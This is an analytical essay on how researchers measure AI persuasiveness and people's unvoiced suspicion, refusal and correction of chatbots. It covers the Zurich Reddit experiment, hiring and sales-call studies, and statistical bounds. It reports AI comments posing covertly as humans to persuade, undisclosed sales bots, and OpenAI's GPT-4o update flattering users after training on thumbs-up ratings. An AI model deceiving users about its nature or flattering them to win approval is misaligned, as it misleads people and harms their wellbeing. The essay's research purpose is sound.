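Most persuasion experiments use an attitude scale. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) paid 820 people to rate their agreement with a proposition from 1 to 5, debate it for about ten minutes with another participant or with GPT-4, and then rate it again. The researchers assigned sides at random, so the side people argued did not indicate what they believed. Participants whose GPT-4 opponent had their personal details had 81.7% higher odds of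 moving towards their opponent's side than those who debated a human. Unpersuaded participants could give the same rating twice, without having to tell an opponent that the argument had failed.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies the same before-and-after method to "voters" who may be people or other language models. We can learn little about refusal from the version with models, because a language model playing a voter has no reason to leave the conversation.

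Researchers who study r/ChangeMyView can count deltas instead. Unlike a rating, a delta is public, and the forum's rules encourage people to award one. Boing Boing's *Reddit's wonderful "Change My View" forum launches its own independent website* (2019) describes house rules that require posters to be willing to change their views. In *suggestion implement a change my view feature*, a user of the discussion site LessWrong proposes borrowing these rules, including that posters must hold the view themselves and be open to changing it if the evidence supports doing so. The user likes deltas partly because they "encourage a person to acknowledge when their view has changed". ChangeMyView's Rule 4 requires users to award a delta once they have acknowledged a change.

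A poster who rejects every argument may therefore seem to have broken the rules by arriving with a closed mind. Moderators would have to judge a poster's openness from their replies, and could remove the post if they decided the poster wasn't open to persuasion. It is unclear how often they did this during the Zurich experiment. A poster who wants to seem open-minded can easily do so by awarding a delta for a minor point.

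The Zurich researchers illustrate the delta with a discussion whose poster wanted higher pay for teachers of in-demand subjects. The poster gave one commenter a delta for raising "factors that I previously ignored", but didn't say they had dropped the proposal. A delta doesn't show how much someone's view changed, which may be why the LessWrong user suggests separate marks for big and little changes. It also misses anyone who changes their mind a week later and never returns to the thread.

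These problems affect human comments too, so they distort the number of deltas more than the comparison between AI and humans. The comparison would be biased only if AI comments were especially likely to receive deltas given out of politeness. That is possible, since most of the AI comments conceded something to the poster, who may have felt obliged to concede something in return.

### The Zurich delta rates and the discarded posts

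*Can AI Change Your View?* reports that the Zurich researchers' AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human comments did. The researchers calculated these rates from the 478 posts that were still up, out of the 1,061 they had commented on.

The missing posts matter for persuasion as well as for suspicion. A poster who is tired of being contradicted may delete the thread, and a moderator may remove a post because its author won't change their view. In both cases the researchers would lose a record of a failed attempt to persuade. Some posters may also have deleted a thread after awarding a delta, perhaps because they no longer wanted their name on the original opinion, but this was probably less common.

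One way to find out how much this could matter is to assume the worst for the AI. Suppose that none of the discarded posts yielded a delta and that posts disappeared at the same rate in all three conditions. Each reported rate then has to be multiplied by 478/1,061, or about 0.45:

| Comments | Reported delta rate | 95% interval | Rate if no discarded post yielded a delta |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Personalization | 0.180 | 0.13 to 0.25 | 0.081 |
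| Generic | 0.168 | 0.12 to 0.23 | 0.076 |
| Community Aligned | 0.090 | 0.05 to 0.14 | 0.041 |
| Human baseline | 0.027 | 0.02 to 0.03 | |

Even then, the personalised comments would have earned deltas three times as often as human ones. The result for the Community Aligned comments is less secure, because the lower end of their interval falls from 0.05 to about 0.023, below the human rate.

Unequal deletion could change these figures, but would have to be extreme to reverse the main result. The personalised comments would fall to the human rate only if 15% of their posts had remained, instead of 45%. The reported intervals are about as wide as expected if around 160 posts remained in each condition, so deletion was probably fairly even.

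The researchers do not say whether the human baseline includes deleted posts. If it does, the published comparison is between the AI's record on surviving posts and the human record on all posts, which could exaggerate the AI's advantage by a factor of up to 2.2. If it does not, the published comparison is fairer, and the worst case above probably understates the AI's performance because it counts missing posts against only the AI.

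The forum totals give a rough check on the worst case, in which the discarded posts yielded no deltas. If the three conditions were about the same size, the reported rates imply about 70 deltas on the 478 analysed posts. That is 15% of those posts, and in the worst case just under 7% of all 1,061. The researchers reported 137 deltas to the forum, and the moderators counted about 1,700 comments, which gives a rate of about 8%. The comparison is imprecise because the totals may include deltas from people other than the poster, or comments outside the 1,061 posts. But if the totals are roughly right, the discarded posts probably did yield some deltas, though at a lower rate than the analysed posts.

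So the claim that the AI comments earned deltas more often than the average human comment still holds, but the size of the advantage is doubtful. The claim that the AI rivalled the forum's best debaters is also doubtful. The researchers ranked the AI comments against individual users who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year, and against the "experts" among them, who had also earned at least 30 deltas before that. The personalised comments ranked in the 99th percentile of users and the 98th percentile of experts. The Community Aligned comments, with a rate of 0.090, ranked in the 88th and 75th. At the worst-case rate of 0.081, the personalised comments could rank no higher than the Community Aligned ones. They would still beat most of these users, but at least about a quarter of the experts would do better.

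More than four in five posters gave the AI no delta. The calculation can't show how many of them had read its comment, or what a delta meant to the people who gave one.

### Paid experiments and people who would have left

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, avoid most of these problems by paying people and asking them directly. Between December 2024 and May 2025 they ran three experiments with 76,977 participants, though some people took part in more than one. British adults recruited through Prolific rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models, and then rated it again. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final opinion between these people and a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The effect was almost 12 points for the March 2025 version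 of GPT-4o.

Participants had to take at least two turns in the conversation to receive a fixed fee, and could take up to ten. They averaged seven turns and nine minutes, which the researchers regard as a sign of engagement. This is plausible, since nobody paid them extra for the other five turns. But they had already signed up for a paid study, passed a short writing test and read a consent form explaining that they might talk to an AI. Anyone who disliked that idea could leave before the researchers assigned them to a group, and would then not appear in the results.

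Depending on the experiment, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out later, after assignment, without giving a final opinion. The researchers found some evidence of differential attrition, meaning that dropout differed between the groups they were comparing.

Differential attrition can make a chatbot look persuasive when it has changed nobody's mind. Suppose that, of 1,000 people assigned to such a chatbot, 700 rate their support for a policy at 60 out of 100 and 300 sceptics rate it at 20. If 200 of the sceptics quit in irritation, the average among those who finish is 55. In an identical control group where everyone stays, the average is 48. A researcher who compared only the final ratings would attribute the seven-point difference to persuasion, although it arose only because sceptics quit.

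Asking for opinions beforehand, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, would expose this particular error, because the people who finished would have started with higher ratings too. It would not reveal whether those who left would have been harder to persuade than those who stayed. For that reason, researchers often estimate the effect among everyone they assigned to a conversation, and not just among those who finished it. If a share *c* of people finish and their opinions move by *e* points on average, while those who leave do not move at all, the effect among everyone assigned is

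*c* × *e*.

With 3.5% of people leaving, an effect of 10 points shrinks only to 9.65. If half of them left, it would shrink to 5.

Hackenburg and colleagues ran such a check by giving everyone who had dropped out a final opinion equal to their first one, and their key results stayed much the same. This assumption would overstate the AI's effect if it had annoyed some dropouts so much that they moved away from its position, but with so few dropouts the difference would be small. Attrition therefore does little to undermine their estimate of the AI's effect on people who had agreed to take part, but it is much harder to know how the result would carry over to people who had not.

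*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) centers on this problem. It draws on an older theory in political science, in which a voter must first receive a message and can then accept or reject it. Paid studies measure acceptance among people whom the researchers have more or less forced to receive the message. In one of the paper's experiments, a chatbot arguing that undocumented immigrants should qualify for lower tuition fees raised support for immigrants' rights to public benefits by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and a three-minute video of a teacher making the case raised it by 0.35. Whether the chatbot introduced itself as a human or as an AI made no measurable difference.

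They then estimated the cost of persuading voters outside a survey, including the cost of getting their attention. The estimate was $48 to $74 per persuaded voter for a chatbot, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods. But they concluded that campaigns can reach large numbers of people much more easily with advertisements, because it is hard to get that many voters to start a conversation with a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues also doubt how far people would keep up long political discussions with an AI outside a study.

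### Persuasion without payment

In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether people would talk to a persuasive AI without being paid. With the agreement of the moderators of seven large Reddit forums, they invited users whose comments had been removed as toxic to talk to a chatbot about how they behaved online. The invitations made clear that it was a chatbot. The experiment ran from August 2023 to April 2024, first with GPT-3.5 and later with GPT-4.

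Of the 7,393 people invited, 893 (12%) agreed to take part. The researchers assigned some of them to a control group that did not talk to the chatbot, and the rest produced 553 conversations. In the median conversation, each side sent three messages. Many participants engaged sincerely, and some expressed remorse, but 21% of the conversations included hostility or trolling. One person asked, "The actual purpose of this bot is to piss me off, right?" The researchers found no significant difference in toxic behaviour over the following month between those who had talked to a chatbot and the control group.

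This experiment shows refusal at several points where a paid study would hide it. Most people never accepted the invitation, some accepted but did not answer the chatbot's opening question, and others answered with insults. It is still hard to tell why 88% did not take part. They may have objected to the chatbot, resented the moderators who had just removed their comment, or not seen the message. A similar invitation to talk to a human moderator would have helped to separate these reasons, but the researchers did not include one.

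When people refuse early, the later conversations can also look friendlier. In the first wave of the experiment, the invitation mentioned the removed comment. About 20% of people accepted, and 29% of the conversations were hostile. For the second wave, the researchers wrote a gentler invitation and made the chatbots more casual. This time 9% accepted, and 11% of the conversations were hostile. The new chatbots may well have been less irritating, but the new invitation may also have attracted fewer people who wanted to argue about their removed comment, in which case part of the improvement came from a change in who took part.

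People who haven't agreed to take part in a study can refuse with even less effort. In *Truth Sleuth & Trend Bender* (Logé and Ghori, 2025), an account openly identified as AI posted comments under YouTube videos about diets and masculinity. Some comments started debates and others got no reaction. One user replied "CHATGPT" with laughing emojis and did not engage further. The trial was small and had no control group, but this reply is a rare case of someone visibly recognising an AI and dismissing its argument for that reason. The users who ignored the account may have dismissed it for the same reason, or may not have cared about the video.

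### Refusing an AI job interviewer

Job applicants have more to lose by ignoring an AI than Reddit users do. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, studied a recruitment company hiring customer service workers in the Philippines. They randomly assigned about 67,000 applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The AI identified itself at the start of the call and said a human would make the hiring decision.

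The researchers had a language model sort the available interview transcripts, which covered 34,109 applications, by how each conversation went. In 5% of the AI interviews, the applicant said they did not want to continue talking to an AI. Some others probably refused less openly. In 12% of the AI interviews, the applicant was unresponsive, distracted or uninterested, compared with 7% of the human ones. Another 14% of the AI interviews ended because the applicant was unavailable, compared with 9% of the human ones. If both differences came from people who disliked the AI but did not want to say so, the true rate of refusal would be about 15%.

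That is probably too high. The AI's delays and misunderstandings may have made some willing applicants lose interest, and the company could have the AI call at times when a recruiter would not have. Recruiters also ended far more interviews early because an applicant did not meet the requirements, and some of those applicants might have counted as disengaged if the conversation had gone on. But applicants who saw the call but never picked up may have left no transcript.

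When applicants could choose between an AI and a human interviewer, 78% of those who made a choice picked the AI, which is good evidence that most of them did not object to it strongly. The other 22% preferred a human, but only 5% of the AI interviews ended with an explicit refusal. These figures are not directly comparable, since someone can prefer a human recruiter and still be content to talk to an AI. Still, many of those who would have chosen a human may well have kept quiet when the company gave them the AI, because they wanted a job and had no obvious right to a different interviewer.

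The way the company offered the choice may also have affected the answers. Of the people who applied in person and gave their answer to a recruiter, 69% chose the AI. Remote applicants received the choice with their interview invitation, and if they did not respond in time, the AI phoned them, explained how it worked and asked which interviewer they wanted. Of all remote applicants, 82% chose the AI. Some may have found it awkward to reject the AI while on the phone with it, and some in-person applicants may have found it awkward to reject the recruiter face to face. Convenience is a simpler explanation for much of the AI's popularity, because applicants could talk to it straight away instead of waiting for an appointment.

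Applicants might also worry about what their choice would reveal. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes later research based on the same experiment, which examined what happens when employers treat the choice of interviewer as information about the applicant. Applicants who chose the AI did somewhat worse on the company's language and analytical tests. An applicant who guessed that employers might notice this pattern could choose a human to look confident, whatever they thought of the AI.

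Jabarian and Henkel also surveyed applicants, who were about equally willing to recommend the company whether they had spoken to a human or an AI. To check for flattery, the researchers sent some of the surveys right after the interview and others after the company had made its decision. The answers did not differ detectably, so fear of hurting their chances does not seem to explain the applicants' good ratings. However, only 14% of the applicants who received the survey completed it, and those who had hung up on the AI were presumably less likely to do so.

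The main hiring result avoids this problem because it includes every application the researchers assigned, whether or not the applicant finished the interview. Even with refusals counted against the AI, 9.7% of applicants in the AI group received a job offer, compared with 8.7% in the human group.

Another hiring study shows how much dropout depends on what people have to do. In *Better Together* (2025), researchers invited all 4,323 applicants for four jobs to a 30-to-40-minute AI interview, and 1,108 (26%) completed it. The other 74% may have disliked the AI, lacked the time or lost interest in the job, but they were not required to say why. Without a group invited to an equally long interview with a human, we can't tell how many were refusing the AI.

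### Hanging up on an AI salesperson

People can hang up on an unwanted sales call without losing anything they wanted. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a sales call from a chatbot or a human worker. According to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, the customers belonged to a financial services company, and the researchers varied whether and when customers learned that the caller was a bot.

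In a study by Luo and colleagues, chatbots that called customers without disclosing that they were bots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When customers learned at the start that the caller was a bot, purchases fell by about 80% and calls became much shorter. The researchers attribute this to customers seeing the disclosed bot as less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was just as competent. Purchases fell less when the disclosure came later in the call.

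Chen and colleagues found no such penalty for a chatbot that admitted to being an AI. Their participants were paid to have the conversation, so they could not easily dismiss it, and they gave up nothing by expressing a different opinion afterwards. The customers could hang up, and agreeing meant spending money. Six years of progress in AI, and of people getting used to it, may also explain part of the difference. A paid study could therefore show that a label has no effect on persuasion even if the same label would make most people outside the study stop listening.

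More recent field results suggest the penalty varies widely. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) tested a voice chatbot that offered jobs to 11,000 truck drivers in China, and found that disclosing that it was a chatbot reduced their response rate by about 11%. Drivers looking for work have a better reason to stay on the line than people who receive a sales call.

Even people who stay on the line may refuse later. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared AI and human callers who asked borrowers to make overdue payments, and found the AI substantially less effective. A year later, borrowers whom the AI had called first had repaid 1% less of the original late payment than those called only by humans. The researchers suggest that people may feel less bound by a promise made to an AI. If so, an evaluation that counted promises would record some borrowers who never paid as persuaded.

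## Correction of AI errors and false statements: what interfaces record

A chatbot user who spots a false statement has to do something extra to leave a record of it, such as typing an objection or pressing a button, and many people do neither. A researcher studying deception may then count these users as deceived, while the company that runs the chatbot may count them as satisfied. When a customer dislikes an AI sales call and hangs up, by contrast, the company at least knows that the call ended early.

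### Four reactions that look alike in a log

If a log contains a false statement and no objection, the user may have been in any of four states:

| State | Example | What the log might show |
|---|---|---|
| Did not notice | A student copies an invented quotation into an essay | Further requests that build on the quotation |
| Noticed and did not care | A parent sees a wrong date in a bedtime story the AI wrote | The conversation carries on as before |
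| Noticed and left | A programmer sees that a suggested command does not exist and looks for the right one elsewhere | The conversation stops |
| Noticed and had no means to object | A study participant has to choose between two answers and knows that both are wrong | A vote for one of them |

Of these four people, the AI deceived only the student. Someone reading the log can't reliably identify the student, because people also end conversations when they have what they need, and someone can build on a quotation while planning to check it later.

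Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, measured how often users don't comment on an AI's failures. They used 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 whose users got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing them. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled the conversations and found failures in 62,557. In 79% of these, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Another 12% had visible failures, and 9% were mixed.

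The most common type of invisible failure was the "walkaway", in which the conversation ends unresolved and the user never explicitly signals failure (definition reproduced in *A paradox of AI fluency*, 2026). In a "confidence trap", the AI states something false with unwarranted certainty and the user accepts it without challenge. These labels describe transcripts, not what users thought. Someone who walked away may have noticed the error or just got bored, and someone who seemed to accept a false answer may not have cared. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of the failure labels in a test sample, but their agreement doesn't show what users believed.

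The 79% also depends heavily on very short conversations. In 63% of the sample, the user sent only one message and so had no later message to object in. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at longer conversations, the invisible share fell to 50%. If every failure in a one-message conversation counts as invisible, then by these figures those conversations account for nearly three quarters of all invisible failures. Potts and Sudhof reply that walkaways are common in longer conversations too.

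Four recent models answered 2,000 of the one-message prompts in a test of whether newer models had the same problem. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, though most of the remaining failures were still invisible. The lower rate is real progress, but no user read the new answers, so the test can't show whether people have become more or less likely to correct an AI.

Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development. Programmers can see that something is wrong when code doesn't run, and Potts and Sudhof suggest that they are also inclined to talk back. A lack of corrections is therefore better evidence of accuracy in programming than in subjects where users can't easily check an answer.

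### Thumbs up and thumbs down

The simplest way to object to a chatbot's answer is to press a thumbs-down button. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites an estimate that 1–3% of users give this kind of feedback. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), Nam, Salawa and Chandra examined nine weeks of logs from 372 developers using a coding assistant inside Google. The developers used the thumbs buttons on about 200 of 36,000 turns (0.6%), in about 2% of their conversations.

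At that rate, 1,000 wrong answers would receive about six ratings. The true number is probably higher, since people have more reason to rate a bad answer than an ordinary one, but most of the errors would still go unrated. The developers were free to complain, and Nam and colleagues attribute the low rate to their lack of motivation to interrupt their work. Earlier research also suggests that frequent requests for feedback make users less satisfied.

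Even when people click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the evaluator doesn't learn why. A thumbs-down could mean that the answer was false, too long or badly formatted. A thumbs-up on a false answer is somewhat better evidence that the user missed the error, but the user may have noticed it and still liked the rest of the answer.

### Rephrasing, frustration and abandonment

Researchers can detect some dissatisfaction from what users type next. Nam and colleagues had a language model judge the sentiment of every prompt that followed an AI reply. It labelled about 7% of all turns negative and 1% positive, providing a signal roughly 13 times as often as thumbs ratings did. Its labels matched human judgements in 75% of a checked sample.

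The method works only if the user writes again. Nam and colleagues therefore had to exclude the third of conversations that had a single prompt, including any in which the user noticed an error in the first answer and went elsewhere. Conversations with negative sentiment lasted about ten turns, compared with four for neutral ones. The software was mostly detecting developers who had kept trying, though developers also have more chances to get annoyed in a longer conversation. Those who were more negative in the first four weeks were less likely to use the assistant in the next four, but the correlation was only 0.15.

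Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for more specific reactions. They read just over 100 conversations and marked where users rephrased a request, said that an answer was wrong, supplied a correction or asked for something missing. Praise was rare, but the user's second message contained feedback of some kind in 30 of 34 conversations from WildChat and 43 of 74 from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models.

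Much of this feedback does not correct a false statement. In one example, a user asks, "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" The first plot was incomplete, but the AI had not said anything untrue. An evaluator who counted every rephrased request as a correction would overestimate how often users noticed false statements.

Automatic detection adds further errors. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to find feedback in whole conversations, it found 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged did contain feedback. At those rates, for every 1,000 messages with feedback, it would find about 360 and wrongly flag about 230 others. Newer models should do better, but they would still miss users who left without writing any feedback.

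*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* avoids this dependence on typing by using people's mouse and eye movements. Its models learned to write responses that people were more likely to point at, and human annotators also rated these responses higher. Such movements can show what a reader who types nothing paid attention to, but they are less useful for detecting deception because people may linger on a sentence they like or one they doubt.

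### Forced choices and conversations without a way out

On Chatbot Arena, people ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and rank them. If both answers contain the same false statement, the ranking records which answer the user preferred but not the error. The problem is worse if an interface offers only "A" and "B". Suppose 1,000 people compare two false answers and 300 of them notice the errors. If 60% of those who notice and 60% of those who don't prefer the better-written answer, the log would show 600 votes to 400 and no corrections. With a "neither" option, up to 300 people could have objected.

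Leaving out a "don't know" option causes a different error, because people with no opinion must guess. If the judges in the Finnish Turing test had been forced to decide, the researchers would have recorded the judges' doubts as firm verdicts.

An interface that keeps asking for another reply can make an unhappy user look engaged if evaluators measure engagement by counting replies. *InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026) had five AI systems interview 450 people about weight management, Asian American identity or the use of AI at work. In pilot tests, people could get stuck when the AI had no more questions and no way to end the interview, so the researchers added one. Some AI interviewers still repeated themselves, and one participant complained, "This is the sixth time you've asked me the same question."

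Ivey and colleagues also found that in the interviews with the lowest comfort ratings, participants often did not tell the AI that a question made them uncomfortable. Instead, they reported the question or left a note in the survey afterwards. This is good evidence that people can object without telling the AI, because the researchers had given them other places to do so. But the objections were to sensitive questions, not false statements, and the paper gives no count of them.

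The silence also affected the AI interviewer, which tended to move on when someone stated their discomfort directly and otherwise kept probing. Participants simulated by a language model usually did state it directly, so testing a chatbot on simulated users could make people seem more willing to object than they are.

A customer service bot's success is similarly hard to measure when customers have no way to reach a human. If the company counts every chat that ends without a transfer to staff as resolved, it can improve its figures by removing the transfer button. It would then count customers who gave up as if they had been helped.

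### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

Before the release, OpenAI tested the update against the existing model on a small share of users. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between side-by-side answers and usage patterns, and the users seemed to like the new version. The company's automated evaluations were also generally good, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy.

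Some of the expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch, reported that the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favourable user data, and it released the update.

Over the next two days, OpenAI monitored early use and internal signals, including user feedback. By Sunday, April 27, it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, citing safety concerns that included mental health and emotional over-reliance. OpenAI does not say which signals led to its conclusion, so it is unclear how much users' complaints contributed.

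The problem here was a poor measure, and there is no evidence of suppression. Thumbs ratings and preferences record whether people like an answer, which is a bad guide to whether it is honest or good for them. Suppression would mean that some test users disliked the flattery but kept quiet because of a rule, the interface or good manners. The simpler explanation is that they liked the answers and said so. The expert testers did voice doubts, but OpenAI gave those doubts too little weight.

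Thumbs-up ratings were an especially poor measure because OpenAI had also trained the update on them. It added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, which OpenAI believes helped weaken the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings will tend to do well in a test that counts them, whether or not it has improved in any other way.

### Politeness towards computers

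People may also judge a computer leniently out of politeness. In interviews, people give kinder answers about an interviewer when that interviewer asks the questions. Nass et al. (1999), in *Are people polite to computers?*, tested whether the same happens with computers. Thirty participants worked with a text-based computer and then rated its performance on the same computer, on an identical one or on paper. Those who used the same computer gave more favourable and more uniform ratings than either other group. A second experiment, with 30 people and computers that spoke, had the same result.

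Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the text-based experiment using the original script. (CASA, or "computers are social actors", is the theory that people automatically apply social rules to computers.) The computer taught each participant 20 facts about American culture, gave them a 12-question test and praised its own teaching. It told everyone they had got eight questions right, although the questions had no correct answers. Participants then rated the computer on 21 adjectives, such as "helpful" and "friendly", either on the same machine or on an identical one next door.

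In the original study, participants gave an average rating of 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other, a very large effect from groups of about ten. With 132 participants, Heyselaar found an average of 5.7 in both conditions. This is strong evidence against an effect of the original size, though the study could have missed a small one. Heyselaar suggests that people were polite to computers only while talking to them was new. Alternatively, participants may have assumed that the two machines were connected and been polite to both. The high ratings in both conditions are consistent with that, but the students may also just have liked the tutorial more than the original group did.

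Studies of other devices have given mixed results. In *The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply*, 25 people who used handheld computers or a smartphone named fewer likes and more dislikes when the device was present, the opposite of politeness. FORRT's replication database, *Are People Polite to Computers?*, lists a 2020 experiment with robots that also failed to find the politeness effect. But Schneider's *Voice Assistants are Social Actors* (2022) found it in an experiment with 100 people. Participants rated a smart speaker better when they answered to the speaker itself than when they answered on a separate computer.

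Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a current chatbot. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that people will apply social rules to chatbots, because the technology is still new and gives stronger social cues than a desktop computer. That is plausible, especially for chatbots that speak. But the experiments measured how generously people rate a computer, and someone who rates a chatbot kindly may still correct its factual errors. The Google developers readily criticised their assistant, typing about seven negative prompts for every positive one. They had a practical reason, since a complaint might get them a better answer and a compliment would not.

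## Estimating suspicion from what people say

Suppose that a share *s* of the people who meet an AI suspect it, and that a share *r* of those people (the voicing rate) say so where researchers can see it. The share who voice a suspicion is then

*v* = *s* × *r*.

A field evaluation records only *v*. If 1% of people voice a suspicion, perhaps 2% had one and half of them spoke up, or 50% had one and only one in 50 of them spoke up. If nobody voices a suspicion, *s* could be anything from zero to 100%, provided *r* is low enough.

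Epidemiologists have the same problem with unreported cases of disease. Stoner, Economou and Drummond (2018), in *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data*, studied tuberculosis in Brazil. They point out that a lot of illness with poor reporting can produce the same counts as a little illness with good reporting, so researchers need outside information to tell the two apart, such as a set of complete records or a separate estimate of the reporting rate. The World Health Organization had estimated that Brazil detected 84% to 91% of its cases, depending on the year.

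Evaluators of AI have nothing as good. The closest substitute comes from the experiments with tipped-off participants, where roughly half to three quarters of them said what they knew when asked. Forum users presumably speak up less often, since nobody asks them. Accusations on a forum are more like voluntary reports of drug side effects. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises against using the rate of such reports to decide how common a side effect is.

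### What 478 silent threads can rule out

In *Can AI Change Your View?*, the Zurich researchers kept 478 posts for analysis and wrote that users never raised concerns about AI. This worked example treats each post as one independent chance for its author to object and assumes that none did. The share of authors who suspected the AI comment is *s*.

If the true value of *v* were 0.63%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no objection in 478 posts. Any higher value would make the silence even less likely, so 0.63% is the 95% upper limit on *s* × *r*. A common shortcut for this limit is 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of chances. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the exact formula for drug trials in which no patient has a side effect:

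1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 478 chances it gives 0.62%, so the shortcut is accurate enough. Dividing the limit by the voicing rate gives the highest share of authors who could have been suspicious:

| Voicing rate *r* | Upper limit on held suspicion *s* |
|---:|---:|
| 50% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 13% |
| 1% | 63% |
| 0.5% | No limit |

These voicing rates are illustrations, not estimates. Hardly any authors can have been suspicious if half of those who were would have spoken up, but most might have been if only one in 100 would have.

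A larger experiment would not solve this, because more data narrows the estimate of *s* × *r* but provides no information about *r* itself. With ten times as many silent posts, the limit on *s* × *r* would fall to 0.063%, but up to 63% of authors could still be suspicious if the voicing rate were 0.1%.

The silence is still evidence that few people were suspicious, and its strength also depends on *r*. If *r* is 5%, complete silence is almost 100 times as likely when 1% of authors suspected the AI as when 20% did. If *r* is 1%, it is only about 2.5 times as likely. The silence is therefore strong evidence that suspicion was rare if ChangeMyView users were fairly outspoken, but much weaker evidence if Rule 3 and the lack of any reward kept nearly everyone quiet.

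The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Other readers of each thread could have objected, which would increase the number of chances and lower the limit. But many of these readers were probably regulars who read dozens of threads, and a regular who had decided never to accuse anyone would have stayed silent in all of them. *Missing data as data* (Basiri and Brunsdon, 2022) recommends considering the effective sample size, the size of a random sample that would be equally informative. If the 478 posts were equivalent to only 100 independent chances, the limit on *s* × *r* would be about 3%. Even with a voicing rate of 5%, up to 60% of authors could then have been suspicious.

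Basiri and Brunsdon also explain why a count of zero doesn't always mean that nothing happened. If a researcher counts burglaries from insurance claims, some neighbourhoods will show zero because nobody was burgled, and others because the victims had no insurance. A statistical model can estimate how many zeros are of the second kind by comparing the number of zeros with the pattern of positive counts. This works only if some counts are positive, so it would not help with the Zurich experiment, where every count was apparently zero.

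*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a drug trial that reports no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. The Zurich researchers did not describe how they looked for suspicion, and the calculation above assumes they would have found every objection. If they would have found only half, *r* is half as large and every limit on *s* doubles.

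### Hits, false alarms and the threshold for accusing

So far, *v* has included only people who accuse an AI because they suspect it. People also accuse humans, and some readers are quicker to accuse than others. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate how well people can tell two things apart from how willing they are to say so.

A *hit* is an accusation against an AI, and a *false alarm* is an accusation against a human. *Sensitivity* is how different AI and human material seem to the reader. The *response threshold* is how much like AI a comment has to seem before the reader makes an accusation. The usual version of the theory assumes that readers' impressions of human comments form a bell curve, and that their impressions of AI comments form another of the same width, further along the scale. Sensitivity is the distance between the two peaks, measured in standard deviations:

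*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *H* is the hit rate, *F* is the false-alarm rate, and *z* converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve.

On the guessing forum r/RealOrAI, the community called 80% of AI items and 33% of real ones AI. That gives a *d′* of about 1.27. Now imagine that the forum banned accusations, and that the same people spoke up only when they were very sure. Their hits and false alarms would both fall, but *d′* would stay the same:

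| How readily people accuse | Hits | False alarms | Hits divided by false alarms | *d′* |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| As on r/RealOrAI | 80% | 33% | 2.4 | 1.27 |
| Only when fairly sure | 15% | 1% | 15 | 1.27 |
| Only when very sure | 3% | 0.1% | 34 | 1.27 |

The rule has raised these people's threshold for accusing without changing their sensitivity, which is their ability to tell AI from human material. An evaluator who counted only accusations against the AI would see them fall from 80% to 3% and might wrongly conclude that people could no longer recognise it.

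In practice, a rule against discussing suspicious comments may also lower users' sensitivity, because they may never learn from one another what to look for. Some may stop wondering about AI at all. But a drop in accusations isn't enough to show either effect, because a higher threshold for accusing someone would produce the same drop.

The word "sensitivity" can be confusing here because in medical statistics it means the share of true cases that a test picks up, which is the hit rate. The hit rate does fall when people become more reluctant to accuse.

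### When a human control arm cancels the voicing rate

To estimate *d′*, researchers need to know how often people accuse humans. This calls for a human control arm, a comparison group in which people meet human-written material under the same conditions. A control arm can also remove the voicing rate from the calculation. If *r* is the same for both kinds of material, and people accuse only when they are suspicious, the ratio of the voiced rates is

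(*s*_AI × *r*) / (*s*_human × *r*) = *s*_AI / *s*_human.

Suppose that 12% of readers suspect the AI comments and 4% suspect the human ones, and that 5% of suspicious readers say so. Then 0.6% of readers accuse the AI and 0.2% accuse a human. The ratio is still three to one, but the difference shrinks from 8 percentage points to 0.4.

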